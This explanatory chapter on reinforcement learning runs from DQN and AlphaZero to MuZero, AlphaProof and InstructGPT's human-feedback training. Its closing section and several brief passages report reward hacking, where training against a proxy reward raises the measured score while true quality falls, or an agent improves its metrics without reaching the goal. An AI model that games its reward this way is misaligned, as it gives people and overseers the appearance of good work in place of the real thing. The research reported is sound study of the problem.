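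In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) built DQN using AlexNet's convolution code for graphics processors. They cropped the game screen to a square because the code required square input.

### From pixels to joystick moves

The Atari 2600 was a 1977 home console with 128 bytes of memory. Marc Bellemare and colleagues had turned its games into a test for learning programs, the Arcade Learning Environment. They chose the games, as *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) recounts, because they are varied, they are interesting enough to stand for real problems, and nobody designed them with an AI experiment in mind. Earlier programs had learned from features that people designed, such as a separate map of the screen for each color, whereas DQN had to learn its own features.

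The program shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 gray pixels and gives the network the four most recent ones, so that motion is visible. Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer process them (the 2015 version had three convolutional layers). The output layer has one unit for each joystick action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each unit estimates the value Q of its action. A single pass through the network therefore evaluates every action. The agent takes either the action with the highest estimated value or a random one. At first all its actions are random, and the proportion falls to one in ten over the first million frames. The agent repeats each action for four frames. Mnih and colleagues reduced this to three in Space Invaders, because the lasers blink and were invisible when the agent saw only every fourth frame.

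Training reduces a squared error, the loss:

L(θ) = [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

Here θ stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. The first two terms are the target, as in the Q-learning rule. Suppose the agent values a move at 2, the move hits a brick for a reward of 1, and the agent values the best next move at 1.5. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. The error is therefore 0.485, and squaring it gives a loss of about 0.235. Backpropagation then treats the target as fixed and adjusts θ to bring the estimate of 2 closer to it.

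Scores vary widely from game to game, so during training the program counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This let the researchers use the same learning rate for every game, but the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

### Experience replay and the target network

Two devices kept DQN stable enough to learn despite the deadly triad.

Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin proposed in the early 1990s, addresses the problems of training on data in the order they arrive. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, while gradient descent works best on a varied mix of examples. The agent's behavior also determines its data. Mnih and colleagues explain that if the agent currently rates moving left highest, most of its new examples come from the left of the screen, and if it switches to moving right, most come from the right. The weights may then swing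 back and forth or grow without limit. DQN instead stores its most recent million steps, each with the action, the reward and the screens before and after, and draws 32 of them at random for every update. Each stored step is used in about eight updates on average, so the agent also learns more from it.

The target network, added in 2015, keeps the training targets from shifting with every update. The screens before and after an action look much alike, so an update that raises the value of one usually raises the value of the other, and with it the target. DQN therefore computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network, the θ⁻ in the formula, and replaces the copy only every 10,000 updates.

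Neither device removes the underlying problem. In the two-state example of divergence, where w starts at 1 and the program updates only state 1, a frozen copy would hold the target at 1.8. The weight would rise to 1.8, then to 3.24 after the next copy, and would keep growing without limit. Parr (2025) tells students in *DQN and Atari Games*, a lecture at Duke University, that the method still has no guarantee of stability. It worked in practice, however, and Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their 2013 experiments, even without a target network.

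For the 2015 paper, DeepMind trained agents on five games with each device switched on or off. Parr reproduces the scores, which come from runs of 10 million frames:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
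| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Experience replay made a larger difference than the target network in every game but Seaquest. The convolutional network mattered just as much as replay. When DeepMind kept both replay and the target network but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer, the Breakout score fell from 317 to 3. Other researchers later came close to DQN's scores with a linear learner, using a fixed set of screen features with built-in assumptions similar to the convolutional network's, such as that an object's position relative to others matters more than its place on the screen. DQN learned to play from reward alone, without human games to copy, but a good part of its advantage over earlier programs came from a network suited to images.

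### Forty-nine games

The 2013 version played seven games and beat an expert human at three of them: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. In 2015 DeepMind extended the test to 49 games, with the same network design and the same settings throughout. It compared the scores with those of a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours:

normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

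Human-normalized scores set random play at 0 and the human tester's performance at 100. The 2013 figures for Breakout were 1.2 points for random play, 31 for the human and 168 for DQN, which gives DQN a normalized score of about 560. Its normalized score for Seaquest is about 6.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN outperformed earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. It reached DeepMind's threshold for human-level play, 75% of a professional human tester's score, in 29 games. In Breakout, the agent learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced behind it and knocked out bricks from the back.

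The deep Q-network scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. The player controls an explorer who must climb down a ladder, cross to another, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key before earning any points. An agent that starts with random moves almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started many training games from positions that human players had reached, some of them close to a reward, and the agent improved substantially. This suggests that the network could process the game's images well enough and that exploration was the obstacle.

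Sparse reward doesn't explain all of DQN's failures. Points are plentiful in Ms. Pac-Man, but DQN reached only 13% of the human tester's level. Mnih and colleagues had already found DQN weakest at games that require long-term strategy.

### What "general" meant

Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose" learning agent of its kind. The design was general, but DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each of the 49 games, and each network played only one. As Hanna tells students, the network trained on Breakout cannot play Pong, although both games consist of hitting a ball with a paddle. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, makes the same point. DQN could not learn an unfamiliar game without retraining, as some tests now require AI agents to do. Its skill could be brittle even within a game. Parr mentions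 that adding irrelevant graphics to the screen can cause strange behavior.

DQN also learned slowly. Each network trained for 50 million frames. It received only one frame in four, so this amounted to about 38 days of continuous play, more than 400 times as long as the tester practiced. The comparison is a little unfair to DQN because it started without any knowledge of the world, while people who play Breakout already know how a ball bounces off a wall, as Kumaran and Hassabis point out.

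### Passing the human benchmark on every game

Researchers spent the next few years repairing DQN's weaknesses, including its tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is then +1 three times out of four, so the maximum in the Q-learning target averages 0.5 instead of 0. Double DQN (2016) chooses the best action with the current network but takes its value from the target network. This reduces overestimation because an action whose estimate is too high in one network by chance is less likely to have too high an estimate in the other.

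By 2019 the best agents beat the human score at 51 or 52 of the 57 games then in the standard set, often by a factor of ten or more, but they frequently learned nothing on the rest. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind built Agent57 for these harder games, and it was the first agent to pass the human score on all 57. It adds an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the agent has a reward to pursue in Montezuma's Revenge before it finds any points. It learns 32 policies, which range from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking and discount future rewards at different rates. A separate component tracks which policies are earning the most and uses those more often.

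Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed the human benchmark. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the reward arrives only at the end of the run. With a discount of 0.99, an agent's horizon is about 100 steps, too short to connect a missed gate to the penalty. Agent57 could select discounts of up to 0.9999, for a horizon of about 10,000 steps, but distant returns are noisy and learning from them takes a lot of data. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play, to pass the benchmark.

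Two years later, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, cut the requirement to 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. One of their changes was to the target network, which stabilizes learning by delaying it, so the effect of a rare reward cannot spread to earlier states until the next copy. Their agent computes its targets with the current network instead. It uses the older copy only as a check, skipping an update if the current estimate is already far from the older one and the update would push it further away.

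The "human" baseline in these results is still a person with about two hours of practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that claims of superhuman play hold only against this baseline, and that agents remain far below the best human players.

### Learning from two hours of play

The Atari 100K benchmark limits an agent to 100,000 actions on each of 26 games. That is a little under two hours of play per game, roughly as much practice as the human tester had. One of the strongest agents on the benchmark is Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), from 2023. It uses a much larger network than DQN and updates it at least eight times as often for each step of play. BBF also periodically resets some of the network's layers to keep it from memorizing so little experience.

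Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, measured BBF at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is the human score. They averaged over the middle half of the results so that a few huge scores would not dominate. Making BBF's network about five times as large lowered the result to 0.72. Training five separate networks and averaging their estimates raised it to 0.96, but took about eight times as much computation as BBF. The averaged estimates were steady enough that they could drop the target network.

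Agents that average near 1 still play very unevenly across games. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) reports that the agent EfficientZero scored 414 points in Breakout against the human's 30.5, but 809 in Alien against 7,128. The best agent compared in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) beat the human at 11 of the 26 games. The selection is also favorable because it excludes games that need advanced exploration. Kapturowski and colleagues doubt that an agent starting from scratch could learn some of the excluded games in so short a time. For ten of the harder games, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still gives its agents 200 million frames each, the same 38 days of play that DQN had.

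### Learning in real time

In all these experiments the game pauses while the agent chooses an action or updates its weights. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays without these pauses. The team, which includes Richard Sutton and the game programmer John Carmack, built it for under $1,000. The robot watches a small screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after an image appears, which is close to human reaction time.

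The robot learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in sessions of five and a half hours each. Its learning algorithm still uses a replay store and a target network, but it copies the target network every 32 frames and reserves a quarter of each batch for the latest experience. The team then moved the trained policies to a second, identical robot, and scores dropped in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In a further test with two of the games, the team let the agent keep learning on the second robot, and its scores improved again.

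## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero: learning combined with search

DQN chose each action with a single pass through its network, without looking ahead. In chess and Go this is a serious weakness, because one reply by the opponent can turn a promising position into a lost one. Between 2015 and 2020 DeepMind built a series of programs that combined a learned network with a search through possible future moves, and each needed less human knowledge than the one before. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, AlphaZero started with only the rules, and MuZero planned its moves without using the rules.

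### AlphaGo: human games, then self-play

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two ways AlphaGo reduced the search. A policy network proposed promising moves, so AlphaGo could ignore most of the legal ones. A value network estimated who would win from a position, so AlphaGo did not have to play every line to the end.

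A 13-layer convolutional network was first trained to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with about 44% for the best earlier result. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results by a policy gradient rule close to REINFORCE. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, while the best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11%.

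Finally, the improved network played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. Training on every position had worked badly. Because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result, the value network had memorized results instead of learning to judge positions.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate human moves than with the stronger one trained further by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, learned better from games played by the stronger policy. AlphaGo therefore relied on human games to select which moves to consider, and on reinforcement learning for much of its evaluation of the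 resulting positions.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### How the search chooses a move

The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, and each legal move is a branch to a new position. The program runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, each of which follows branches down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move on the path. At each branching point, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

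Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after this move, and P is the probability the policy network gives the move. The search has tried this move n times and all the moves from this position N times in total. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and N is 49. Move A has a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.2 and 40 visits, so its score is 0.5 + 0.2 × 7/41, or about 0.53. Move B has a Q of 0.4, a P of 0.6 and 9 visits, so its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 7/10 = 0.82. The next simulation explores B, although A has the higher average, because B has a higher P and far fewer visits. If the network gives the new position a value of 0.7, B's average rises from 0.40 to 0.43. If B's average instead stayed at 0.4, the search would try B 27 more times before returning to A. The second term shrinks as visits accumulate, so in the long run the search most often visits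 the move with the highest average.

When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks its best move and so passes only the value of the resulting position back up the tree. One badly overrated position can then determine the choice, for the same reason that taking a maximum made DQN overestimate the values of its actions. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so a neural network's errors tend to cancel out.

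### AlphaGo Zero: the search as teacher

In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games to train its Go program. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with random weights and learned entirely from games against itself. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value.

The main advance was to use the search during training as well as in play. A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the program trains the network to predict the search's choices. Suppose that the search in the example continues for 800 simulations, 600 of them through A, 150 through B and 50 through other moves. The training targets are the shares of visits, 0.75 for A and about 0.19 for B, where the network had said 0.2 and 0.6. The next search starts from better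 probabilities and finds better moves still. For each position, training reduces the loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here v is the network's prediction of the result, and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the probability the network gives it, and π is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. A small extra term, omitted here, penalizes large weights.

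Training on search results greatly reduces the credit assignment problem in Go. REINFORCE makes every move of a won game more probable, including the mistakes. The search instead provides a separate target for each position, which can favor a different move from the one the program played.

Self-play also needs variety, which dice had supplied in backgammon. AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it also chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always taking the most visited one.

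After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips designed for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. Imitating human play had held the program back in Go. An identical network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

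Search and network architecture contributed to the improvement alongside reinforcement learning. A larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, its network reached 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. Silver and colleagues also compared different networks trained on the same games. Residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train by adding a block's input to its output, added over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

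### AlphaZero: one design for three games

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported a first match in which it did not lose any of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish. Some chess programmers considered the conditions unfair to Stockfish, which had a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. For a fuller test, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move:

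| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (smaller version) | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

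The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second.

*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, and calls it surprising that one design could master such different games. Convolutional networks suit Go, where a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, but they suit chess less well because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, as it had with DQN on Atari.

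The only human knowledge built into AlphaZero was the rules and a few related choices, such as a grid-shaped input and exploration noise set according to the usual number of legal moves. Every simulation needed the rules to work out the position after each move and to recognize the end of the game.

### MuZero: planning with a learned model

Many practical problems have no such rulebook. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rules inside the search with a learned world model, which has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as the last 32 Atari frames, into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and the probability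 of each action. The search works as in AlphaZero, except that it moves between hidden states instead of board positions.

MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and action probabilities rather than the next screen or board. Its hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or board, so it can ignore a flickering background that has no effect on the score. Earlier planning programs for Atari had tried to predict whole screens and did worse than programs that did not plan. To train the model, MuZero runs it forward five steps using the actions from a recorded stretch of play. It then compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the action probabilities with the search's visit counts, and the values with the later results.

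MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds per move in Go, about 100 times as long as in training, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the exact rules, as AlphaZero does. On Atari, its median score over 57 games was about 20 times the human tester's, after 20 billion frames (more than ten years of play) per game. A version that reran the search on recorded play to get new training targets scored about seven times the human level with 200 million frames.

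Planning helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. Scores stopped improving beyond about 100 simulations per move, and the trained agent did well with just one. But search still mattered during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, the same network trained with Q-learning instead of search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero fell short of the human tester on six games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than random play in Skiing, so planning had not solved the exploration problem.

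MuZero also remained partly dependent on the game's rules. It planned with a learned model instead of a simulator, but it still trained on games played in a simulator, which supplied the legal moves in the current position, the result of each move played, and the winner. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to generate this training data.

### From board games to theorem proving

These systems worked in games that a computer can simulate exactly, quickly and as often as necessary, with unambiguous results. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games had been an hour-long experiment in the physical world, a single machine would have needed about 5,000 years. The search would also have favored moves that exploited any error in the simulator or the scoring. The board games hid nothing from the players, and Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games such as poker, in which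 each player has private information.

Formal mathematics meets the same conditions. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program checks every step, so an agent can treat a proof as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved and each move is a proof step. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to this game. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started with human data, using a language model trained on human text, code and proofs. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into many millions of Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove as practice. For each of the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original.

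At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry program, it earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, so an exact proof checker was useful but not essential.

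### "Reward is enough" and its critics

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, argues that maximizing reward could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence. Researchers usually give each ability its own problem, such as recognizing objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. According to slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches, this has brought great progress in specialized areas but made the separate abilities hard to combine. The paper instead proposes a single goal in a complex environment. A squirrel that maximizes food, for example, has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and watch for rivals. Similarly, AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate objective for each, because winning required all of them.

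AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), which introduces a conversation with Sutton, presents the hypothesis as a claim that maximizing reward may be enough to understand intelligence, while TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) presents it as a claim about how general intelligence will emerge. AlphaZero supports the second claim for board games, but general intelligence is a much larger step.

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its evidence consists of solutions that merely happen to be consistent with it. Almost any behavior maximizes some reward if one chooses the reward afterward. The 2021 paper does predict that powerful learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. But it doesn't specify how powerful or how complex,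 so one could always blame a failed experiment on too weak an agent or too simple a world.

Critics also asked where the rewards would come from, since few tasks outside games have an agreed score. The paper's answer is that the choice of reward may matter little in a rich enough world. Even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually need to understand tides and persuade people to help. This shows that maximizing a simple reward can require intelligence, but it leaves the exploration problem unsolved, and the resulting agent may not be useful to anyone.

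A single number also cannot express every goal. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue for separate rewards for separate objectives, partly because an agent that maximizes one total may trade safety for performance. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions a goal must satisfy for a reward to represent it. One condition is that no objective takes absolute priority over another. No ordinary reward function can represent, for example, a refusal to accept even a tiny increase in the risk of an accident for any amount of profit.

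Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximizing reward cannot explain knowledge, perception or imitation. He compares the hypothesis that it can to radical behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior by its past consequences. The comparison fits MuZero less well, because MuZero learned an internal model and planned with it, although reward was its only goal.

The most serious practical objection is the amount of experience that learning from reward requires. AlphaZero needed far more games than any chess player could play in a lifetime, and the real world is much more complicated than chess. "Reward is enough" offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which it says depends on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the agent. Reward could therefore be enough in principle, but learning from it could still be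 too slow unless the agent starts with some human knowledge.

### The "Era of Experience" and Silver's company

Silver and Sutton returned to the argument in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that language models have since learned a great deal from human text, but argue that high-quality human data is running out and that imitation alone cannot produce knowledge that people don't yet have. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

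Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience, rather than in short, separate conversations. They also suggest more concretely where rewards could come from. A network could learn to combine existing measurements, such as heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels, into a reward for the user's goal, then adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This would make reinforcement learning possible without an exact win condition, but the agent might learn to improve the measurements without achieving the goal. Sutton has since proposed OaK, a design for agents that keep learning after release.

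Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). Its investors include a British government fund, Sovereign AI (2026). Investors valued the company at $5.1 billion when it had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*.

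Ineffable Intelligence plans to apply AlphaGo Zero's approach to knowledge in general. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to scientific ideas through its own experience "in a world built to teach it," without pretraining or imitation. Such a world is easy to create for Go, because the rules are short and simple to program. For most other subjects, the company would first have to build one.

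## InstructGPT: reinforcement learning from human ratings applied to a language model

AlphaZero started with random weights and had to discover everything about chess except the rules. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI started instead with GPT-3, a network that had already learned to predict text from a large part of the internet. They trained it further with a reward based on human ratings and called the result InstructGPT. Later that year OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT.

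### The transformer and pretraining

A language model works with tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also reflects its position in the text. A stack of layers, 96 in the largest GPT-3, revises these vectors. A final calculation turns the last vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

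GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its main operation, attention, lets tokens affect one another. A layer calculates a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares a token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. For example, if the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be plural to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. If the last token's query scores 2 against "keys" and 0 against "cabinet", and the other words are ignored, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the information in the result comes from "keys". Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, then passes every vector through a small, ordinary neural network.

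Earlier language networks read one word at a time and tended to lose information about distant words. A transformer can directly use any earlier token within its context, the stretch of text it can take in at once. During training it also processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel, which suits graphics processors.

Pretraining reduces the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Predicting such varied text well requires grammar, many facts and the conventions of computer code, so the model learns some of each.

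A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives an example in which a large model from Meta was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly answered George W. Bush, but then continued with the governor of Florida and several lines of what looked like scraps of web pages. A model with further training gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

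### Text generation as a decision process

*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual description of text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each transition adds that token to the text. The language model is the policy, since it outputs a probability for every action. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

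Without pretraining, exploration would be hopeless. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers, nearly all of them gibberish. InstructGPT's training starts from GPT-3, which already writes readable sentences.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and PPO

Few language tasks come with a score that can serve as a reward. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues addressed a similar problem in Atari games and simulated robotics. They asked people which of two short clips showed better behavior, trained a network to predict those choices, and used its predictions as the reward. Researchers at OpenAI applied this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models in 2019 and to summarizing text in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the varied requests that customers typed into an early version of InstructGPT.

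OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers in a supervised stage, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and judging answers is generally easier than writing them. A reward model then learned to give each answer a number r that accounts for the rankings. It was a language model with 6 billion weights, modified to output a single number. The formula that connects rewards to choices is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

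P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 means that raters should prefer the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training reduces −ln P for the choices that raters made. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the answer with the higher reward and 1.31 if not. The trained reward model predicted the choices of its own raters 72% of the time and the choices of raters it had not learned from 70% of the time. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a rater's choice roughly as well as a second rater's choice did.

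In the last stage, the model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase this objective:

average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + c × average of [ ln π(z) ]

The first average covers the prompts x and the model's own answers y. π₀ is the supervised model from the first stage, which stays fixed. The term with β (beta) penalizes the model for drifting away from π₀. With a β of 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as under π₀ loses 0.23 from its reward, and one that has become a thousand times as probable loses 0.69. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second average covers passages z from the pretraining data, and c sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues added it because the model had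 become worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. This addition reversed most of the decline and worked better than increasing β.

The algorithm that does the adjusting is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. It is a policy gradient method with a critic, like the pole balancer of 1983. The critic estimates the value of the unfinished answer at each token, and the advantage A measures how much better things turned out than it expected. Generating answers is expensive, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. This is risky because the batch came from a slightly older policy. PPO therefore limits what each token can contribute:

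min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here ρ (rho) is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" keeps that ratio within ε (epsilon) of 1. If ε is 0.2, the objective for a token with a positive advantage stops increasing once the token's probability has risen by 20%, so raising it further on this batch gains nothing. PPO's clipping limits how fast the policy changes from batch to batch, and the drift penalty limits how far it moves in total from the supervised model.

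### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned its trainers' tastes. Most test prompts came from people already using an earlier version of InstructGPT, which favored it somewhat, but raters also preferred InstructGPT on prompts written for GPT-3.

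Some of this improvement came from imitation. Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model of the same size better measures what the later stages added. InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time. Even this figure does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the supervised model had not trained on the raters' comparisons. All these models had the same architecture in the narrow sense.

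The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. That little training is unlikely to have taught the model most of its abilities. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its training prompts were in English and few concerned code. This suggests that GPT-3 already had these abilities and that the training made them easier to use. Lambert calls this the elicitation view and accepts it for such light training. But he rejects the stronger claim that training after pretraining only ever changes a model's style, because longer reinforcement learning on mathematics has since raised scores on many reasoning tests.

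### Too much optimization

A reward model only approximates what people want. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with an obvious answer, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they told raters to reward humility, and that the reward model learned this preference.

To measure what happens when training pushes such a reward too far, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large reward model that they treated as the truth. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then trained language models against the smaller ones. The score from the small reward model kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score closely followed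 this curve:

R = d (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the true score is 1 when d is 1, peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and falls back to 0 when d is 7.4. By then the model would be no better than when it started, although its measured reward would be higher than ever.

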